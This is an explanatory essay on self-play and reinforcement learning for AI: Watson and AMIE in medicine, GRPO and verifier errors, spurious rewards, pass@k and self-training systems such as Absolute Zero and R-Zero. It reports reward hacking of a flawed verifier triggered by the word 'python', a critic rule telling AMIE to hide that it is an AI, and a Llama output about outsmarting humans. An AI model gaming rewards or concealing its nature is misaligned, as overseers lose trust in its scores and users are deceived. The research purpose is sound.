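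Even a high agreement rate doesn't show that Watson's advice is right. Suppose a tumour board picks the best treatment for 90 patients out of 100, and Watson agrees with the board on 80. If Watson repeats all ten of the board's mistakes, it is right for only 70 patients. If it instead finds the best treatment for those ten, it is right for 90. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to know which treatments worked best, for example from a trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without Watson's advice.

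A low agreement rate is equally hard to interpret. Norden attributed the South Korean result to different guidelines for stomach cancer. In one Chinese review, cost was the main reason for disagreement. In Mongolia, a hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson's advice nearly 100 per cent of the time. Its patients may well have received better care than before, but its doctors were the least able to notice a mistake.

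IBM knew about these limits. In one presentation, Norden said that the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company and damage its business, because IBM was already selling the product.

### How AMIE practised with simulated patients

AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests what might be wrong with them. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe a version built on Google's language model PaLM 2. Its starting data also included 11,450 medical exam questions and about 89,000 transcripts of real visits to doctors. Transcripts miss many conditions, so the team added self-play:

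1. AMIE wrote descriptions of patients with 5,230 different conditions, using web pages about who gets each condition, its symptoms and its treatment. Each description included the diagnosis.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient. Another played a doctor who knew nothing about the patient in advance, and a third decided when the conversation was over.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, knew the diagnosis. It told the doctor copy how to improve, for example by asking questions that would point towards the right condition.
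4. The doctor copy interviewed the same patient again, with its earlier attempt available to it. It went through this cycle of criticism and revision twice.
5. The team discarded conversations that failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and trained AMIE on the rest, along with the real data. The new version then played all the parts in the next round.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations. AMIE had built each patient around a known condition, so the critic had a definite diagnosis to check against. But that diagnosis was right only for the invented patient. If a web page described the symptoms wrongly, AMIE could learn the error and still pass its own test. The critic's advice also revealed something about the answer, so a revised conversation might reach the right diagnosis on too little evidence. Training could then reward jumping to conclusions.

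The critic also judged qualities such as empathy, which have no exact answer. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the critic's criteria. One was that the doctor copy should not reveal that it was an AI chatbot.

The simulated patients were also easier to interview than many real ones because they were instructed to answer honestly. In a separate simulated test, AMIE handled many personalities but diagnosed patients with low English literacy less accurately.

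### The comparison with doctors

Tu and colleagues then compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in a randomised trial. Trained actors played 159 patients, using scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. Each patient had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without being told which was which. Three specialists assessed each pair, also without knowing which was AMIE.

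AMIE's list of likely diagnoses was more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first suggestion or up to ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made things up or appropriately referred patients for further care.

The trial favoured AMIE in some ways. The doctors were not used to diagnosing people by live text chat, and AMIE's longer answers may have seemed more caring. Nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, whereas much of primary care is ruling diseases out. The trial's patients were invented too, although people outside the training loop wrote and acted the scenarios.

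It is also unclear how much self-play contributed. AMIE's diagnoses were about equally accurate when it worked from the doctors' conversations instead of its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions. It may have learned some of this through self-play, but it may also have learned it from the medical text it was trained on beforehand. Tu and colleagues did find that the critic improved the simulated conversations. A language model rated those conversations, and they had checked that its ratings broadly matched those of specialists.

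### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. A doctor watched each patient chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

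The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. The preprint reports three occasions on which they added to or corrected what AMIE had said. In one, AMIE had referred to a past operation as if it were still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of such interventions at up to six.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Other doctors, who did not know which treatment plans were AMIE's, rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

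Some of this accuracy could reflect AMIE's influence on the clinic's doctors, who had received its suggestions before the appointment. The final diagnosis came from patients' records eight weeks later. A test had confirmed it in only 46 cases, and the others relied on a clinician's judgement. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the confirmed cases, so its influence on the doctors is unlikely to explain most of the result.

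More importantly, the AMIE in this study was Google's newer Gemini 2.5 model with detailed instructions and no additional medical training, rather than the version trained by self-play. Brodeur and colleagues used conversations with simulated patients only to refine those instructions. The study is encouraging about medical chatbots, but it doesn't test whether skills learned from simulated patients carry over to real ones.

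### Why AMIE did better

The Boston study suggests that the starting model explains much of the difference. Watson's recommendations depended on a few hundred cases written by one or two doctors. Gemini did not depend on such a small set because it had learned a great deal of medicine from ordinary text.

AMIE also practised on an easier question, the patient's diagnosis. The writer of an invented patient chooses the diagnosis, so a critic can check a conversation against it. The best treatment depends on what would happen to the patient afterwards, which the writer can't decide. A critic given the hospital's preferred treatments would only have made Watson better at imitating them.

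The two systems also differed in when outsiders tested them, which matters because testing can reveal mistakes that the training data can't. AMIE was tested by blinded specialists and on independently written scenarios while it was still a research project, and a doctor supervised every chat when it was first used with real patients. IBM was already selling Watson when doctors abroad discovered that its advice suited some of their patients poorly.

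Treatment advice also has to keep up with new evidence. Watson's trainers had to add new literature and cases whenever standards changed, and Mark Kris, who led the work at the hospital, called updating it "a struggle". In 2017 Norden suggested basing Watson's recommendations on standard guidelines instead. A later version of AMIE similarly consults current clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs as it plans a patient's care, according to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*.

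## Language models: what reinforcement learning adds to the starting model

AMIE needed a critic to judge its conversations, but in mathematics and programming an ordinary program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks to train language models. The model attempts each problem several times, a verifier marks every attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The problems usually come from people, though some models now write their own.

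Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. RLVR has greatly raised test scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already do after pretraining.

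### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek-R1 used a version of RLVR called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight. It produces each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program on a set of tests. It gives a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
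3. The training program computes an "advantage" for each answer i, which measures how much better it did than the group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. The program changes the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. In a simplified version that treats each answer as a single choice, a step of size 0.1 raises the chance of a right answer from 25 to about 30 per cent. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer's advantage would be only 0.38 and the wrong answer's would be −2.65.

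The group's average replaces the value estimate used in other systems, so GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict success. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If an answer contains a mistaken step and still ends up right, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the answer.

When all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8 per cent chance of at least one success in a group of eight. A model trained with RLVR therefore learns mainly from problems that it already solves some of the time.

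### Mistakes by the verifier

A verifier for mathematics has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, and many don't do this reliably. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, cite an audit in which four versions of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Tests for programs more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong code. On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from one programming benchmark, an automated attacker found a code change that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

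Some models can learn well even when many of their rewards are wrong at random. In one experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. It still scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9 per cent when trained without the errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 per cent of the questions.

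Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In a controlled test, researchers made a verifier wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The trained model's true accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after training with an accurate verifier. This is the same kind of failure as box surfing in hide-and-seek, because the training score stays high in both cases.

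### Habits that Qwen had and Llama lacked

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares how two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded to the same training. Both practised Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The training used an older method, related to GRPO, that learns a value estimate. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

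Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. As Qwen's score rose, it checked results and backtracked more often.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent when the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholder text, so longer answers alone didn't cause the improvement.

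Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. This makes sense because the verifier still rewarded only correct solutions during the reinforcement learning that followed. The examples had to show the model a way of searching, such as dropping a sum that overshoots the target, because training can't reinforce backtracking in a model that never backtracks. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the searches that succeeded.

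A model can also learn these habits from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues further pretrained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical documents, selected for these habits and rewritten. With practice, it then improved about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on documents with few such habits improved little. This is good evidence that the earlier training data determined how much Llama could gain from practice, at least on Countdown. The experiments covered only one puzzle and small models, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

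### Training with random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. It scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
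|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each answer had a 50 per cent chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards almost never improved models from other families. The two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards.

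Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65 per cent of them, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. The answers with code were right 61 per cent of the time, and the others at most 35 per cent. Training raised the share with code to over 90 per cent, even when the rewards were random or wrong. Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

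Random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down, so it is less obvious how they could strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at 50 per cent reaches its upper limit at 60 per cent. Further upward pushes then have no effect, but downward pushes still do. A token that starts at 85 per cent would reach its upper limit at 102 per cent, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks its upward pushes, but it does block downward pushes once the probability falls to 68 per cent. Overall, clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably.

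Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but provides no useful learning signal by itself. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team.

The initial score was also misleadingly low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards* by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard, well-chosen prompt.

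### Test problems in Qwen's pretraining

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, and it gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem in a set released after Qwen2.5, and Qwen's rate of correct answers fell to 2 per cent.

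The researchers then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When the rewards were reversed, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0, performance collapsed. If Qwen's general skill at mathematics had explained the earlier gains, random rewards should have helped here too.

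Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen predicted the answers to leaked problems better but the text as a whole worse. They located a group of layers that seemed to trigger the recall, and could increase or reduce the gain on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening the signals of certain units there. They found no such pattern in Llama or OLMo, though the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of having memorised test problems.

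Leaked problems probably don't explain everything. Yan and colleagues saw a small improvement on new problems too, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest it had learned to lay out its solutions better. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that unreliable rewards also helped Llama, but only on two of the task types tested. Recall and the Python habit may also overlap, since some of the solutions Qwen produced from incomplete problems contained code.

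Qwen's scores on MATH-500 therefore did rise, but most of the gains did not come from better mathematical reasoning. On AIME 2025, an American competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The abstract of the revised paper, from February 2026, states that large gains from random rewards need not "reflect genuine capability improvements". The original warning still holds. A new training method that raises Qwen's score on an old benchmark may have taught it nothing, so researchers also need to try random rewards, other models and new problems.

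### Counting success over many attempts

The dispute about new abilities depends on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems. Researchers don't know p, so they generate n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

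Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. On a test with two problems, for example, training might make the model much better at problem A, but only by making it rely mostly on a method that doesn't work for problem B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before training | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |
| pass@1 after training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
| pass@100 before training | Nearly 100% | 95% | 98% |
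| pass@100 after training | Nearly 100% | 10% | 55% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer. But given 100 attempts and a way to recognise success, the original model would usually solve both problems, while the trained model would usually solve only one.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several models in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

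| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to be right on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems. On the 2024 AIME, another model trained from Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of 30 problems, all among the 23 that the base model could solve. In programming, the base model could solve all but one of the 20 listed problems that the trained model solved.

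A model that makes hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, where an answer has to pass every test.

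They conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but did not add new kinds of reasoning. The evidence for a loss of ability is weaker. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, and three of the six slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1. Longer training with GRPO clearly narrowed the range of problems solved, but not every algorithm had this effect.

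AlphaGo Zero went far beyond its starting point by practising. To explain why language models do not, Yue and colleagues point to the enormous number of possible texts. A game of Go played with random moves still has a winner, whereas random tokens almost never produce a solution. Pretraining makes practice possible by supplying plausible attempts, much as human replays did in StarCraft II, but it also keeps most attempts close to what people have written. When a smaller model instead learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, it did better than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) tested.

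### Longer training and harder problems

In May 2025, Nvidia researchers challenged this conclusion with ProRL, a method that trains models for longer and on more varied problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On many tasks the trained model stayed ahead of its starting model at large k, and it solved some tasks on which the starting model had failed every time. The benefit was greatest where the starting model was weak, and some mathematics benchmarks showed no gain at large k. The ProRL results therefore partly agree with those of Yue and colleagues on mathematics, where Qwen models have had extensive pretraining.

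Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems provide another exception. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score rose above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. The answers had so many decimal places that an exact match was almost impossible, so the researchers gave partial credit for coming close. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 90 earns 0.45 and an answer of 50 earns 0.25. The model could then learn which attempts were better, even when no answer in a group was exact. Llama did not pass its own best of 16, even with correct rewards.

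*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such gains can arise when a model practises simple steps it can already solve, because it can then combine them into long solutions that were missing from the base model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten million attempts. If practice on single steps raises the rate to 90 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem about 35 per cent of the time.

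A related difficulty is that the problems most in need of new reasoning give no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by arguing that a curriculum, which controls the order of problems, can extend what the model can solve. The short early games in Generals.io served the same purpose.

### Missing from the model, or too improbable to find

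A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it could in principle write any text, and "not in the base model" can't be taken literally. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many samples, even random tokens would include a correct solution. By that standard, training could never add anything. It would be strange to say that training only sharpened AlphaGo Zero's play, even though its random starting network could also have played every move it later learned.

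It is more useful to ask how many attempts a solution would take. With 256 attempts, a model has a 92 per cent chance of finding a solution that it produces once in 100 tries. It will almost certainly miss one that it produces once in a million, and the test can't distinguish that solution from one a million times rarer. If all 256 attempts fail, that is strong evidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent. A base model that never solves a problem in such a test might therefore still solve it with more attempts.

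For GRPO, a very low success rate is little different from zero. At a rate of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit, easier problems or a stronger model's solutions can raise the rate until ordinary training works. The results on both sides are therefore compatible. Yue and colleagues showed that the base model can solve much of what trained models solve if it is given a few hundred attempts. The later experiments suggest that training can also produce solutions that the base model would need far more attempts to find.

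A more reliable model is valuable in itself when nobody can check hundreds of answers. If a verifier can check them during use, the base model's wider range may be more useful. These experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning has added to the much larger models behind recent mathematical discoveries.

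## Language models that set and answer their own problems

Some language models train on problems they write themselves. One copy of the model, the proposer, sets problems, and another, the solver, practises on them. This has worked best where a program outside the model checks the problems. If the model's own answers are used to decide what is right, the model can learn to give the same wrong answers more consistently.

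### Absolute Zero: problems a Python interpreter can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to play both parts. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
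- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes the program.

Take a program that adds up the digits of a number. For deduction, the solver might have to work out that 472 gives 13. For abduction, it would have to find a number whose digits add up to 13, such as 49. For induction, it would have to write the program from pairs such as 472 → 13 and 60 → 6, and pairs it hasn't seen would test the result.

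Training repeats four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different one. For deduction and abduction it writes a program and an input. For induction it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. The system rejects the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the problem.
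3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the interpreter checks each answer.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and training updates the weights they share.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right twice earns 0.75, and one that it gets right once earns 0.875. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing, because the solver would learn little from it. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver rarely solves. The reward is also noisy. If the solver has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, and the problem will earn nothing.

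Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people:

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

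The models made large gains in mathematics even though they practised only on programs. Some of these gains may be recall, because the tests include MATH-500, which a related Qwen model could partly complete from memory.

The 7B Coder model averaged 50.4 over the two subjects. The best earlier model of its size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 selected problems, but it started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that starting point. Several models trained on human mathematics problems also did better at mathematics, scoring up to 45.8. The results show that self-made problems can compete with human ones, but not that they are better.

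Training the proposer made a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the plain 7B model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both and 39.8 before training. Training on deduction problems alone gave an average of 43.3.

### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that nobody supplied problems or answers for the reinforcement learning. The model started with one example program, which returned its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

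However, the base models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, which is why the proposer could write a working Python program from the start of training and why the gains depended so much on the base model. People also wrote the interpreter and the prompts, and chose the three types of problem.

A Llama model training on problems it had written itself wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage doesn't show that the model had such a goal, but Zhao and colleagues took it as a reason for human oversight of such training.

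### R-Zero: a vote instead of an interpreter

Most questions cannot be answered by running code. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to train a model without a code interpreter. They made two copies of a base model and trained them separately, one to write mathematics questions and the other, the solver, to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

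If p is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch

This is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the label. This filter is meant to remove questions that are too easy or so confused that the vote means little.

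After three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base had risen from 42.6 to 49.1. To find out how good the labels were, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct:

| Round | Labels that were right | Base model's accuracy | Accuracy of the solver from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
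| 3 | 63% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

In the first row, a vote among ten answers was right far more often than a single answer from the base model, so the solver could improve by imitating the vote. But as the questions grew harder, the labels became less reliable, and by the third round more than a third were wrong. One of R-Zero's developers acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

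The 4B model's score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. A 0.6B model had peaked after the first round. Bad labels are a likely cause, but Huang and colleagues did not separate their effect from that of other changes, such as changes in the kinds of question the proposer wrote.

### How a vote spreads a mistake

Suppose that 45 per cent of the solver's answers to a question are the same wrong answer, 40 per cent are right, and the other 15 per cent are scattered among other wrong answers. A vote over enough answers selects the most common wrong answer. Training then gives that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer, including the right one, a reward of 0.

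With group-relative updates, the wrong answer's advantage is (1 − 0.45)/0.497 = 1.11 and the right answer's is −0.90. If each answer counts as a single choice and each update has a step size of 0.1, the shares change like this:

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 5 | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 89% | 8% | 3% |
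| 15 | 99% | 1% | Less than 1% |

The average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 40 per cent to 1 per cent, so the training score doesn't reveal the problem. Each update makes the next vote more likely to go the same way. R-Zero's filter would drop the question once more than seven of ten answers agreed, but by then the mistake would be well established.

If the right answer had started with 45 per cent, the same process would have led the model to give it almost every time. Voting strengthens whichever answer leads, so it helps on average when the leading answer is usually right. Luck also affects the result, because with only ten samples per vote, the right answer in this example would win more than a third of the time, and a few early wins could tip the model towards it.

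### *Survive or Collapse*: filtering the problems

Many researchers have tried to prevent such failures by improving the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that it matters more which problems enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in seven configurations on the deduction task from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts a program's output.

When the filter was on, it admitted a program only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, it admitted any response with the right format. The solver's reward depended on either the interpreter's output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer received a larger reward when the solver failed, as judged against either the interpreter's output or the answer the proposer claimed was correct.

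Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small control language with 15 operators, such as addition and comparison. Each program returns one whole number, which is always the same for a given input. The base model had not been trained on the language, so its earlier training on Python could not affect the result.

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the control language |
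|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | About 14% | About 53% |

In Python, every configuration with the filter learned, and every one without it ended below 1 per cent, far worse than before training.

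Solvers judged by whether their answers agreed failed much as in the voting example. Within about 200 steps, all 16 answers to a problem usually matched, and almost none were right. Bad problems made matching easier because nothing in them pointed to a different answer. The reward was therefore highest on bad problems, which should have counted least.

Solvers judged by the interpreter failed for another reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run, so a solver could reason correctly and still miss the recorded answer. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time. Such programs can't be written in the control language, and there these solvers stayed close to where they had started. An accurate reward was therefore enough to prevent collapse in that language, but not to produce clear learning.

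Agreement worked surprisingly well with the filter on, given that the filter checks the problem and never the solver's answer. It would admit a valid program even if a wrong answer led by 45 per cent to 40. A likely explanation is that careful attempts tend to reach a working program's one correct output, while mistakes scatter. The same filter might not be enough for questions with a popular misconception. The experiments also used one fairly small model and a task that an interpreter can screen, so they don't show that filtering would work for R-Zero, where no program can tell whether a mathematics question makes sense.

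Pu and colleagues also describe a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When there was no filter and the solver was judged by agreement, giving the proposer access to the interpreter made the Python model collapse faster. They suggest that a proposer with this access writes cleaner, more uniform problems, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The evidence is a difference in speed between two runs that both ended near zero. In the control language, the run with interpreter access finished higher, at 38 per cent compared with 18, so the effect may not be general.

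### Warning signs that test scores miss

A filter can also accept programs it should reject. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed and compared three measures. Both roles were judged without the interpreter.

With a 5 per cent leak, accuracy on test problems of the same kind fell only slightly, from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent. But the solver was already becoming confident in wrong answers on the training problems, where the gap between its agreement and its real accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

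When the leak rose from 20 to 40 per cent, accuracy on the same kind of problem fell from 65.1 to 0.4 per cent. A broader test score, which averaged in other programming tasks, was still 32.9 per cent, slightly above its level before training. Someone watching only the broad score would have seen nothing wrong until the leak reached about 70 per cent.

Checking a sample of training answers against an independent source is therefore the most useful early warning, because it shows whether agreement is rising faster than accuracy. Only the sample needs a verifier, so this could help even where checking every answer would be impractical.

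Loosening the filter later in training did not work either. One run used the strict filter for 150 steps, then switched to one with a 5 per cent leak. At step 500 it scored 48.1 per cent, against 68.6 per cent for a run that kept the strict filter throughout. This is odd, since a 5 per cent leak from the beginning had barely harmed the test score. Some of the difference may be variation between runs.

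Even with the strict filter, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped at step 440. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems were entering the training pool, mainly because the rest no longer suited the solver's level.

### Seed examples and the variety of problems

A proposer that runs out of ideas limits the solver even if every problem is valid. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, measured how much variety models produce with and without "seed" examples, which are problems that people supply to start the process. They generated 1,000 queries under each condition and compared their Vendi scores, a measure of how many distinct kinds a collection contains:

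V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between queries, divided by the number of queries. A thousand copies of one query score 1, and ten equal-sized groups of identical queries score 10 if the groups have nothing in common.

Without seeds, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. The models also favoured different topics, so each one's pretraining strongly affected which questions it generated. The 175 human-written seeds scored 20.0. Prompting a model with the whole seed collection raised its score to 29.1, while building on one or a few examples gave scores closer to the seeds' own.

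Good seeds can therefore lead a model to write more kinds of question than the seeds contain, although the comparison with the 175 seeds is uneven because a larger collection has more room for variety. These were also tests of prompting, so they don't show how much a solver would learn from the extra variety.

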